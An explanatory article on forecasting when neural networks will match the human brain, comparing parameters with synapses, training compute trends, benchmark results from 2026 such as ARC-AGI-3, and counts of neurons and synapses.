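# Forecasting whether neural networks will match the human brain

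## Neurons, parameters, training and loss

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many simple, connected units loosely modeled on the brain's nerve cells. Neural networks underlie today's language models, image generators and most other systems called AI. Because of this similarity, researchers have long compared networks with brains. To forecast when networks will match the human brain, they count the brain's parts or estimate how much it computes, find the same quantity for the largest network of the day, and extend the trend in networks until it reaches the brain's level. How useful the forecast is depends on which quantity the forecaster picked, how well anyone can measure it, and whether the trend continues.

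Neural networks have been compared to the brain since they were invented. In 1943 the neuroscientist Warren McCulloch and the logician Walter Pitts published what BrainFacts' *Brain Primer* describes as the first mathematical model of how neurons process information. They treated each neuron as a logic device that is either on or off, and argued that a network of these devices could carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025), they were trying to describe the nervous system and accidentally laid the foundation of artificial intelligence.

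### The neuron and the unit

A biological neuron is a cell that signals electrically. Branches called dendrites carry incoming signals towards the cell body. If the combined excitation there passes a threshold, the cell fires a spike, a brief all-or-nothing pulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon ends in synapses, the junctions through which one neuron influences another, usually by releasing a chemical that makes the next cell more or less likely to fire. Synapses vary in strength, and their strengths change with experience.

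An artificial unit keeps only the outline of this. It multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the results, adds one more number called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed curve, the activation function f:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Suppose a unit has three inputs, 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, with weights 0.8, −0.4 and 0.3, and a bias of −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.2, and adding the bias gives 0.7. A common activation function, the rectifier, turns negative totals into zero and leaves others unchanged, so the unit's output is 0.7. If the first input drops to zero, the total becomes −0.1 and the output is 0. The weights are analogous to synaptic strengths, and the bias to the firing threshold. The output is a single number with no timing information, and people usually compare it to a neuron's firing rate. Real neurons do more than this sum, but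 how much more is disputed.

The weights and biases are the network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Units come in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A layer of 1,000 units that each take the same 1,000 inputs has a million weights and 1,000 biases. Almost all of a network's parameters are therefore connection strengths, so forecasters compare parameters with synapses rather than neurons.

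The architecture is the plan of a network: what units it has, how they connect and how information flows. Four kinds come up repeatedly in forecasts:

- A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image, so that it can detect an edge or an ear wherever it appears.
- A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step and feeds its own earlier state back in as an input.
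- A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, lets each position in a text draw on the others through an operation called attention.
- A mixture of experts holds many alternative blocks of parameters and uses only a few of them for each input.

The last of these complicates size comparisons, because such a network has two parameter counts, total and active, and the total can be many times larger.

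### Pretraining and its loss

A new network's parameters start as random numbers. In pretraining, the developer runs a very large body of text through the network, which predicts each next token (a word or a piece of a word). After every batch of text, an algorithm called backpropagation calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the error, and the training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce the error. OpenAI says it trained gpt-oss, a language model whose parameters anyone can download, on trillions of tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argues that most of the methods in modern AI only harness the intelligence that comes out of this one simple process.

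Pretraining loss is the average error in predicting text that the model has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural logarithm. Do the same for every other token and average the results:

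loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

Suppose the model gave "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.3 and "chocolate" 0.1. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.20 and 2.30, and the loss is their average, 2.17. Papers also call this quantity cross-entropy or log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, here about 8.7, and is in effect the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0. The vocabulary of gpt-oss has 201,088 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a loss of about 12.2.

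Real loss values for leading models were secret until November 2026, when Pachocki published OpenAI's. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses mean that the typical (geometric mean) probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%. The losses are low because the test text is computer code, which is more predictable than prose. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured 13 models on one fixed dataset from its own codebase.

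Losses are comparable only if the dataset is fixed. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that scores shift with both the data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. If a model's total error on a passage is 1,000 units and the tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, the loss is 1.0. A tokenizer that cuts the same passage into 900 longer tokens gives a loss of 1.11 for the same skill. Losses from two companies therefore can't be compared directly, and even OpenAI's series may contain a break in the trend between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, where the company changed tokenizers.

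### Reinforcement learning

A second limitation of loss, and a more serious one for forecasting, is that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining (Kaplan, 2026). In this later stage, the model attempts tasks, a person or an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the kind of output that scored well more likely. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches models to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants, among other things. Raschka similarly says that models gain knowledge in pretraining and that later training lets them use it.

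Capabilities can improve a lot with little change in pretraining loss, so loss alone can hide progress. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models with roughly equal pretraining losses. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase reports a similar pattern over a longer period, with little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later.

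Reinforcement learning has its own trends. Microsoft AI (2026) plotted the scores of its model MAI-Thinking-1 on mathematics and programming tests during this stage of training, and describes them as climbing log-linearly over many thousands of steps. This means that multiplying the number of steps by a given factor adds about the same number of points each time. Going from 100 steps to 1,000 adds about as many points as going from 1,000 to 10,000, though the second increase takes ten times as many steps.

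### Compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on decimal numbers. FLOP/s is the number of such operations done per second. Estimates for the brain are usually speeds, measured in FLOP/s, while estimates for training runs are amounts of work, measured in FLOP. Multiplying a speed by time gives an amount of work. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, about what a leading AI chip of 2023 could do at full speed, does 8.6 × 10²¹ FLOP in 100 days.

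The three-input unit above needs three multiplications and three additions, or two FLOP per weight. The same holds roughly for a whole network, so that running a model costs about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token. Training costs about three times as much per token, because backpropagation needs roughly two further passes' worth of arithmetic. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text this gives

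- running: 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token
- training: 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in all

The developer trains the model once but needs compute every time someone uses it. In this example, the total compute for running the model exceeds the training compute after 30 trillion tokens. The rule needs correcting for mixture-of-experts models, where only the active parameters count, and for full attention, in which each token draws on all the text before it. Full attention adds compute that grows with the square of the text's length, as Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, explains in a comparison of models on long inputs.

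It is not obvious whether to compare a brain with a network's running compute or its training compute. Running compute resembles what a brain does from second to second, while training compute resembles a lifetime of learning, or perhaps evolution. Forecasters have tried all three comparisons.

### Growth on a logarithmic chart

Training compute has grown so much that an ordinary chart of it shows a nearly flat line followed by a nearly vertical one. Charts therefore use a logarithmic scale, on which equal distances represent equal multiplications. On the chart of record training runs that the writer Dror Poleg maintains, each vertical unit is a tenfold increase, or one order of magnitude. A straight line on this chart means exponential growth, in which the quantity multiplies by the same factor every year.

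The slope of the line gives the doubling time. A doubling is 0.301 of an order of magnitude, so

doubling time in years = 0.301 ÷ (orders of magnitude per year)

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months (0.301 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 years). Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) found in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* that training compute doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every 6 months afterwards.

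| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Time to grow 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute before 2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) | 1.5× | 20 months | 17 years |
| Training compute from the early 2010s (Sevilla and colleagues) | 4× | 6 months | 5 years |
| Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) | 5× | 5.2 months | 4.3 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar since 2023 (Epoch AI) | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 17 years |

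A forecaster in 2010 who extended the old trend by ten years would have expected six doublings, a 64-fold increase. At the new rate, there were twenty doublings over the same period, an increase of about a million-fold.

Some trends in AI are linear rather than exponential. Epoch AI also keeps a Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and the highest score on it has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The index has no meaningful doubling time because its zero point is arbitrary.

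Scaling laws, the fitted formulas for how loss falls as networks grow, have yet another shape. In the simplest version loss is a power of compute:

L = k × C^(−α)

The power law relating loss to compute is a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic. With an exponent α of 0.05, chosen for illustration, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89, an 11% fall. Halving the loss would take 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute.

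An exponential trend over time can be extrapolated directly to a date, but a scaling law is a power law in compute, so getting a date from it also requires an assumption about how fast compute will grow. If compute grows fivefold a year, the million-fold increase takes 8.6 years. If spending on chips levels off, that date will be wrong even if the scaling law is correct.

### The common form of a forecast

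Forecasts of this kind need a quantity now, a growth rate and a threshold, and they find the date by division:

years to go = (orders of magnitude between now and the threshold) ÷ (orders of magnitude per year)

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that its training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If matching the brain took 10²⁸ FLOP, a figure chosen here only because it is round, the gap would be a factor of 20, or 1.3 orders of magnitude. At a growth rate of 0.7 orders of magnitude a year, training runs would close that gap in 1.3 ÷ 0.7 = 1.9 years, in the spring of 2027. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate runs from fourfold to sixfold a year, which gives 2.2 and 1.7 years, so over a gap this small the uncertainty about growth changes the date by only a few months. The threshold matters much more, because if it is too low by a factor of 1,000, the date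 moves back by 4.3 years, and an error of that size is plausible for facts about the brain.

When a trend is slow, an error in the threshold shifts the forecast date more. Epoch AI applied the same method to the length of training runs, which has grown about 1.4-fold a year. It estimated that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense, and concluded that frontier systems would reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. At that rate of growth, misjudging the threshold by a factor of 1.5 shifts the date by more than a year. For training compute, the same error shifts the date by three months.

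The quantity need not be physical. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 it reported that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019 and predicted that within five years AI would do many software tasks that take people a month. The best horizon was then about an hour and a working month is about 167 hours, so reaching a month would take 7.4 doublings, or 52 months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) dispute that the growth is exponential, so they accept neither the date nor the calculation behind it.

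## Decide what matching the brain would mean

A forecast needs a threshold, and "as sophisticated as the human brain" is too vague to be one. In June 2025, The New York Times reported that Meta was preparing a laboratory for a hypothetical AI that "exceeds the powers of the human brain". The neuroscientist Dean Burnett objected that the phrase means nothing until someone specifies which powers. In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, Burnett (2025) points out that power in physics is the rate of using energy, measured in watts. The brain runs on about 20 watts and a large language model needs far more, so AI passed the brain long ago by that measure.

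People who compare networks with brains usually have one of four targets in mind:

- **Equal size:** the network has as many parameters as the brain has synapses.
- **Equal computation:** the network's hardware does as many operations per second as the brain, in FLOP/s.
- **Equal efficiency:** the network learns from as little experience as a person does, and on as little energy.
- **Equal performance:** the network does what people can do, as well as they do it.

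A network can meet any one of these criteria without meeting the others. For example, anyone with 200 terabytes of storage could fill it with 10¹⁴ random two-byte numbers and call them the parameters of a network. The network would have roughly as many parameters as the brain has connections, but its output would be noise until someone trained it. Trained models of the same size can also need different amounts of computation. A mixture of experts with 10¹⁴ parameters, of which 2% are active, needs 4 × 10¹² FLOP per token, the same as an ordinary network a fiftieth of its size.

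Computation depends mostly on the hardware. A chip that does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is within the wide range of estimates for the brain, could in principle run a billion-parameter network on 500,000 tokens per second. The output would still have the mistakes of a small network.

Small systems can also learn from little data. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde describes training a small transformer from scratch on about 1,000 visual puzzles, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of a test set in which each puzzle has its own rule, to be worked out from a few examples, but it can't do anything else. As for performance, IBM's Deep Blue, which was not a neural network, beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov 3½–2½ in 1997, as Mordecki (2026) recalls in *Hostages*, an essay on AI and the mathematical profession.

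In practice the targets are correlated, because larger networks trained with more compute tend to perform better, so forecasters use size or compute as a stand-in for performance. The forecast then depends on a second claim, that a network matching the brain in size or compute would also match it in performance. The trend in parameters can show when a network will have 10¹⁴ of them, but it is no evidence that such a network would think as well as a person.

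### Could any network do what a brain does?

A forecast of equal performance assumes that some network could do what the brain does. The usual mathematical argument for this is the universal approximation theorem. In its classical form it concerns networks with a single layer of units between input and output. Take any continuous function f of d inputs, each between 0 and 1, and any permitted error ε greater than zero. Then there is some number of units N, with suitable weights, for which

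|f(x) − (a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N))| < ε for every input x

Here σ is the activation function, wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias of unit i, and aᵢ is the weight on that unit's output. For continuous activation functions, the theorem holds exactly when σ is not a polynomial.

The rectifier r, which turns negative numbers into zero, shows why this works. Three units can compute r(x) − 2r(x − 1) + r(x − 2), a triangular bump that rises from zero at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, falls back to zero at x = 2, and is zero everywhere else. With enough narrow, overlapping bumps of the right heights, a network can trace any continuous curve as closely as anyone likes.

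*Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (Kratsios, Brugiapaglia and colleagues, 2026) extends the result to a very broad class of networks in which information flows one way, including transformers. Under mild technical conditions, a family of these networks can approximate every continuous function if and only if it contains some operation that is more than a weighted sum plus a constant. Almost every architecture in use has such an operation, so the theorem gives no reason to expect one of them to match the brain before another.

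The theorem applies to a brain if we treat the brain as a function from its present state and sensory input to its next state and actions, and assume that this function is continuous. It then implies that some network can imitate one step of the brain's activity to any desired accuracy, but it puts no limit on the network's size. With ten bumps along each input, a function of two inputs needs about 100 bumps and a function of 1,000 inputs needs about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, more than any computer could hold.

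The outlook is better for functions that a short calculation can produce. Kratsios and colleagues prove that a network for such a function needs only about as many units as the calculation has elementary steps. One example is finding the shortest route between every pair of points on a map with k points. Under the general theory, the network might have to grow as a power of 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error, with an exponent proportional to k². A network that copies the known method step by step grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. So if the brain's behavior comes from a manageable number of simple operations, a network of manageable size can reproduce it.

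The theorem guarantees that suitable weights exist but doesn't provide a way to find them. Training uses a limited set of examples and may never reach those weights. For instance, a network can compute a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data by a fixed series of simple operations, if somebody sets its weights by hand. But Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, cites hash functions as something that no method can feasibly learn from examples.

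The strongest dissent comes from *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), in which Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed to have proved that learning human-like behavior from data is intractable, meaning that the work grows so fast with the size of the problem that no efficient method exists. They imagined an engineer who can draw as many samples as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. She has to find a program of limited length that picks an appropriate behavior slightly more often than chance. If 5 of 100 possible behaviors are appropriate, she only has to beat 5% by a small margin. They claim she can't do even that reliably.

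Van Rooij and colleagues based their argument on a problem that theorists already knew to be intractable. The solver gets a source of examples with yes-or-no answers, and a guarantee that either a short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to determine which is true. Anyone with an efficient learner that finds a better-than-chance program whenever one exists could solve the problem by running the learner and testing its program on new examples. Because the problem is intractable, they concluded that no such learner can exist.

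Guerzhoy replies that the same argument would rule out tasks that networks can already learn. Every step still holds if "human behavior" is replaced with "the labels in ImageNet", a well-known collection of photographs that networks learned to classify in 2012. Every step also holds for judging whether an image is brighter or darker than average grey, which is trivial to learn. According to Guerzhoy, the mistake is in the word "whenever". The puzzle requires a learner that can handle any source of examples, including sources built to defeat it. Human behavior is a single source with a lot of structure. For example, chess players follow the rules of chess, and natural images are made of edges and surfaces. Learning from a structured source like this can be easy even if the general problem is intractable.

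The reply refutes the proof but leaves the question open, as Guerzhoy himself says, because nobody has shown that human behavior is learnable either. A corrected proof would need a mathematical definition of "human-like" and would have to allow for architectures that suit the data, as convolutional networks suit images. Without such a proof, evidence about what training can find has to come from trained networks.

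### The gap in data and energy

Trained networks are furthest from the brain in efficiency. Mordecki estimates that a person encounters 10⁸ to 10⁹ words by adulthood, and that the largest models are trained on about 10¹³ words or tokens. The models therefore need 10,000 to 100,000 times as much language.

Mordecki gives these as rough figures, but the human one is easy to check. Over 20 years, 10⁸ words is about 14,000 a day, or an hour and a half of speech at 150 words a minute. The upper figure, 10⁹ words, is 137,000 a day, or 15 hours of speech. That would fill nearly every waking minute, so the true number can hardly be much higher.

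The ratio is hard to interpret and may not be a fair comparison. Children also learn from sight, touch and the results of their own actions, which a word count leaves out, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. But a language model learns more languages and subjects than any person. Corrections for these differences would have to be very large to remove a factor of 10,000.

An energy comparison should multiply a brain's power by a lifetime and a training run's power by a few months. The usual comparison, 20 watts against megawatts, leaves out time. A brain running at 20 watts for 20 years uses 3.5 megawatt-hours. A hypothetical training run that draws 10 megawatts for 100 days uses 24,000 megawatt-hours, almost 7,000 times as much. But each person has to grow up separately, while a company trains a model once and serves millions of people with it. The neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov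 told Quanta Magazine that researchers disagree about whether to count evolution as part of the brain's training.

Efficiency may also get worse as models approach the other targets. Developers have improved their models partly by training them on more text and with more power, which takes the models further from the brain in data and energy use. Extending the trend in training tokens would therefore never give a date for equal efficiency.

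### Performance in late 2026

Performance is the target most people care about and the hardest to define, because whether AI matches humans depends on the test. In late 2026, AI performed at or above human level on some tests and well below it on others.

ARC-AGI-3 comes closest to a direct comparison between people and machines in learning something new. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, built this set of 135 small puzzle games, played on a grid of 64 by 64 colored cells, and explains the design in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players get no instructions and have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. The games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols, only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two completed every level on their first encounter.

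The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level the human baseline h is the middle result among the testers who finished it. A model that takes a actions scores

S = (h/a)², with h/a capped at 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and a model that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, a model that matches the baseline on the first four and fails the last scores 10/15, or 67%. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, the model can reason for any length of time between actions without losing points. The test measures how much experience a player needs, not how much computation or energy it uses.

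In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5%. In September OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on an adapted one. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports 70.3% and 100% for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard setup is the same for every company and lets the model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also lets the model keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the standard setup, 81.2%.

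The standard setup makes companies' results comparable, and ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* argues that a truly general AI should be able to cope with it. But human players remember their own thoughts between moves, so the adapted setup seems more natural for a comparison with people. In that setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. By this measure, a network has overtaken people in learning efficiency, though it needed an enormous amount of text before it played its first game.

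The model does not match the brain's energy efficiency. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in the test set. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the electricity equivalent of the brain's work was worth 0.067 cents. Comparing the model's price with that last figure exaggerates the gap, because the price covers much more than electricity. But the model still cost over 25 times as much as the testers' pay.

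The average person scores below 100% on ARC-AGI-3, because the baseline leaves out testers who failed a level and squaring penalizes those who were slow. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. A forecaster who says "human level" therefore has to choose between the average tester's score and the benchmark's 100%.

Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time did so on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra, so the professional still did better on most projects.

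Epoch AI set a stricter standard the same month, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* It gave six recent models tasks from its own research and other work, and its staff graded the results by hand against what they expect of an employee. No model met that standard on any task. On average, Claude Fable 5.2 got 82% of the way to the standard and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, stop at their first attempt and miss the most important findings.

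In mathematics, by contrast, AI has helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed that no one had managed to prove. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, so the proof shows what a mathematician and a model can do together. Models also do very well on mathematics tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult problems. The same model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs.

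### Why one strong result is not enough

An AI that proved the Riemann hypothesis might still fail at a routine research task, even though people would expect a person who proved it to manage one. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, calls extending this expectation to AI a fallacy of composition, which means assuming that what is true of a part is true of the whole. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

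The technical report on ARC-AGI-3 offers an explanation. It argues that current models can automate a field if they have enough knowledge of it and if answers can be checked exactly, because developers can then train them on a great many scored attempts. Lean provides such a check, but nothing comparable exists for judging which finding in a report matters most. In September, Marcus (2026) predicted on similar grounds in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* that the model would have trouble with open-ended real-world tasks, and Epoch AI's results in November support his prediction. The Remote Labor Index fits this explanation less well, because freelance work has no exact check either, yet the best score on the index rose about sixteenfold in 13 months.

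AI's abilities are so uneven that there is no single date on which it matches the brain. A usable performance forecast specifies the test and its version, the human standard, and the conditions under which the model works. The version matters because the ARC Prize Foundation builds each new test around whatever AI still can't do, and plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. The conditions alone can decide the outcome. Suppose someone had bet in March 2026 that a model would score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by December. They would win the bet with the adapted setup and lose it with the standard one.

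## Compare sizes and extend the size trend

Forecasts of when a neural network will match the brain in size can differ by decades, even though size looks like the easiest target to forecast because both have parts that people can count. Forecasters can count the brain's neurons or its synapses, and they can measure a network's size by several counts. The date they get from the same brain and the same network depends on which counts they compare.

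### Counting neurons

The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain comes from a method called the isotropic fractionator, which *Larger Fish Have Larger Brains With More Neurons* describes. Researchers grind preserved brain tissue in a detergent that dissolves the cells' outer membranes but leaves each nucleus whole. They stain the nuclei, count them under a microscope in a few small samples of the liquid, and scale up to the full volume. They then use an antibody that labels NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons, to find what fraction of the cells are neurons.

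Suppose 100 millilitres of liquid contains all the nuclei from a piece of tissue, with 5 million in each millilitre. If every cell has one nucleus, the tissue had 500 million cells. If 40% of the nuclei carry the label that marks neurons, 200 million of those cells were neurons. In the whole human brain, about half the cells are neurons. *The uniqueness of the human brain* gives 86 billion neurons and 84 billion other cells.

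The figure of 86 billion rests on four brains, from men aged 50 to 71. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates what four brains can tell us about people in general. Their mean was 86.1 billion and their standard deviation 8.1 billion, so the 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

86.1 ± 3.18 × 8.1/√4 = 86.1 ± 13 billion

or 73 to 99 billion. Another group used the same method on the brains of five women aged 71 to 84 and got a mean of 67 billion, with an interval of 61 to 73 billion. Goriely finds no good explanation for the difference. The men's brains were heavier, but among the five women a heavier brain did not go with more neurons.

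This uncertainty hardly affects a forecast. The highest of these limits is 1.6 times the lowest, and a quantity that doubles every 2.4 years grows by that much in 20 months. Older estimates would have affected a forecast more. According to Goriely, they ranged from 3 billion neurons in 1895 to 1 trillion in 1981, a difference equal to 20 years of growth at the same rate. Textbooks then settled on 100 billion without any clear source.

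### Counting synapses

Synapses are too small and too numerous for this method. In *Stereology of Neuronal Connections*, Tang, Nyengaard and colleagues (2003) counted them in the neocortex (the brain's folded outer sheet) of five young men. They measured the volume of the neocortex from slices of one hemisphere and took small blocks of tissue at random. They then cut the blocks into sections less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre thick and photographed neighbouring sections with an electron microscope.

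They counted a synapse only if it appeared in one section and not in the next. A large synapse runs through more sections than a small one, but each has only one last section, so both have the same chance of entering the count. After correcting for tissue that had shrunk by 22%, they found about 280 million synapses per cubic millimetre. The neocortex had an average volume of 590,000 cubic millimetres, which gives

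2.8 × 10⁸ × 590,000 = 1.65 × 10¹⁴ synapses

The five men's synapse counts ranged from 130 to 193 trillion. The team saw only about 288 synapses per brain, so each one stands for nearly 600 billion others, and they put the resulting error at about 14% for a single brain. Decay after death seems to have little effect on the count. *Total regional and global number of synapses in the human brain neocortex* (2001), the team's earlier paper on the same count, reported that leaving the brains of a dog, a cow and three pigs for two days lowered synapse density by only 3.9%, which could have been chance.

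There is no comparable count for the rest of the brain. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, estimated the brain's total number of synapses from the neocortex's share of its volume (about 80%) and energy use (about 44%). Given 1.4 × 10¹⁴ synapses in the neocortex, the whole brain would have about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ if synapses are proportional to volume, and about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ if they are proportional to energy use.

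People often give a range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ instead, and AI Impacts found a source that did so with no citation. The upper end would require a higher density than Tang and colleagues found. *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979) reports 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre in one layer of one frontal region. If the whole neocortex were that dense, it would hold 6.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses. But the 1979 study counted synapse outlines, and Tang and colleagues warn that this method can overcount because a section is more likely to hit a large synapse than a small one. A recent simulation, *Multi-scale spiking network model of human cerebral cortex*, assumes 660 million synapses per cubic millimetre, or 3.9 × 10¹⁴ over the same volume.

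Estimates per neuron are even less reliable. Tang and colleagues found 6,940 synapses per neuron in the neocortex. BioNumbers' *Number of synapses in cortex* lists 29,800, with a warning that the figure does not appear in the cited source. *On human nanoscale synaptome* (Nowinski, 2024) cites a separate study of 158 neurons that found 29,642 per neuron.

The figure of 7,000 synapses per neuron applies only to the neocortex. Multiplying it by the brain's 86 billion neurons is a common mistake, and the result, 6 × 10¹⁴, is too high because most of those neurons are small granule cells in the cerebellum, which have only a handful of synapses each. Nowinski multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron and then halves the result, because each synapse belongs to two neurons. Halving would be wrong with Tang and colleagues' figure of 6,940, which is the total number of synapses divided by the number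 of neurons and so already counts each synapse once.

The best evidence therefore points to 2 or 3 × 10¹⁴ synapses. The comparisons below use the wider range of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ because most forecasts use it. If networks double in size every 2.4 years, they would reach the top of that range eight years after the bottom.

### GPT-3 in three units

GPT-3, the language model OpenAI described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), has 175 billion parameters and 96 layers. It represents each token as a list of 12,288 numbers, and the length of this list is called the model's width. In each layer, attention first mixes in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. The units in the feed-forward blocks are the parts of a transformer most like neurons.

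Each block has four times as many units as the model's width:

- **Units:** 4 × 12,288 = 49,152 per layer, and 96 × 49,152 = 4.7 million in all. The brain has about 18,000 times as many neurons.
- **Weights per unit:** 12,288 coming in and 12,288 going out, or about 24,600. This is 3.5 times the number of synapses per neuron that Tang and colleagues found in the neocortex.
- **Parameters:** 175 billion. The brain has roughly 600 to 6,000 times as many synapses.

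Multiplying the first two figures gives 116 billion weights, two thirds of the model. Nearly all the rest are in the attention operations, which have no obvious counterpart among neurons.

GPT-3 is therefore far smaller than a brain on two of the three measures, but already ahead on the third, connections per unit. It has few units, but each has a very large number of connections. Only the estimates near 30,000 synapses per neuron would put the brain ahead on this measure.

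Parameter counts also grow faster than unit counts. The smallest model in the GPT-3 paper has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives it 36,864 units and 125 million parameters. The full GPT-3 has 128 times as many units but 1,400 times as many parameters, because widening a network adds both units and connections per unit. DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher, described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), has 60% more parameters than GPT-3 but only 11% more units. A forecaster who applies the growth rate of parameters to neurons will get a date that is too early.

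### Total and active parameters

A mixture-of-experts model needs two sets of counts because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026 for anyone to download, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. It has 61 layers and a width of 7,168. The first layer has an ordinary feed-forward block of 18,432 units. Each of the other 60 layers has 385 smaller blocks, called experts, with 2,048 units each. In each of these 60 layers, one expert is always on, and the model picks eight of the other 384 for each token.

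The total number of feed-forward units is

60 × 385 × 2,048 + 18,432 = 47.3 million

and the number active for any one token is

60 × 9 × 2,048 + 18,432 = 1.1 million

Each unit has three sets of 7,168 weights, two coming in and one going out, or about 21,500.

| Count | GPT-3 | Kimi K2.5, total | Kimi K2.5, active | Human brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units or neurons | 4.7 million | 47.3 million | 1.1 million | 86 billion |
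| Weights per unit, or synapses per neuron | 24,600 | 21,500 | 21,500 | about 7,000 in the neocortex |
| Parameters or synapses | 175 billion | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 100 to 1,000 trillion |

Between 2020 and 2026 the network grew sixfold if we count total parameters, but shrank by four fifths if we count only active ones. The brain is 100 to 1,000 times larger than Kimi K2.5 by total parameters and 3,100 to 31,000 times larger by active parameters.

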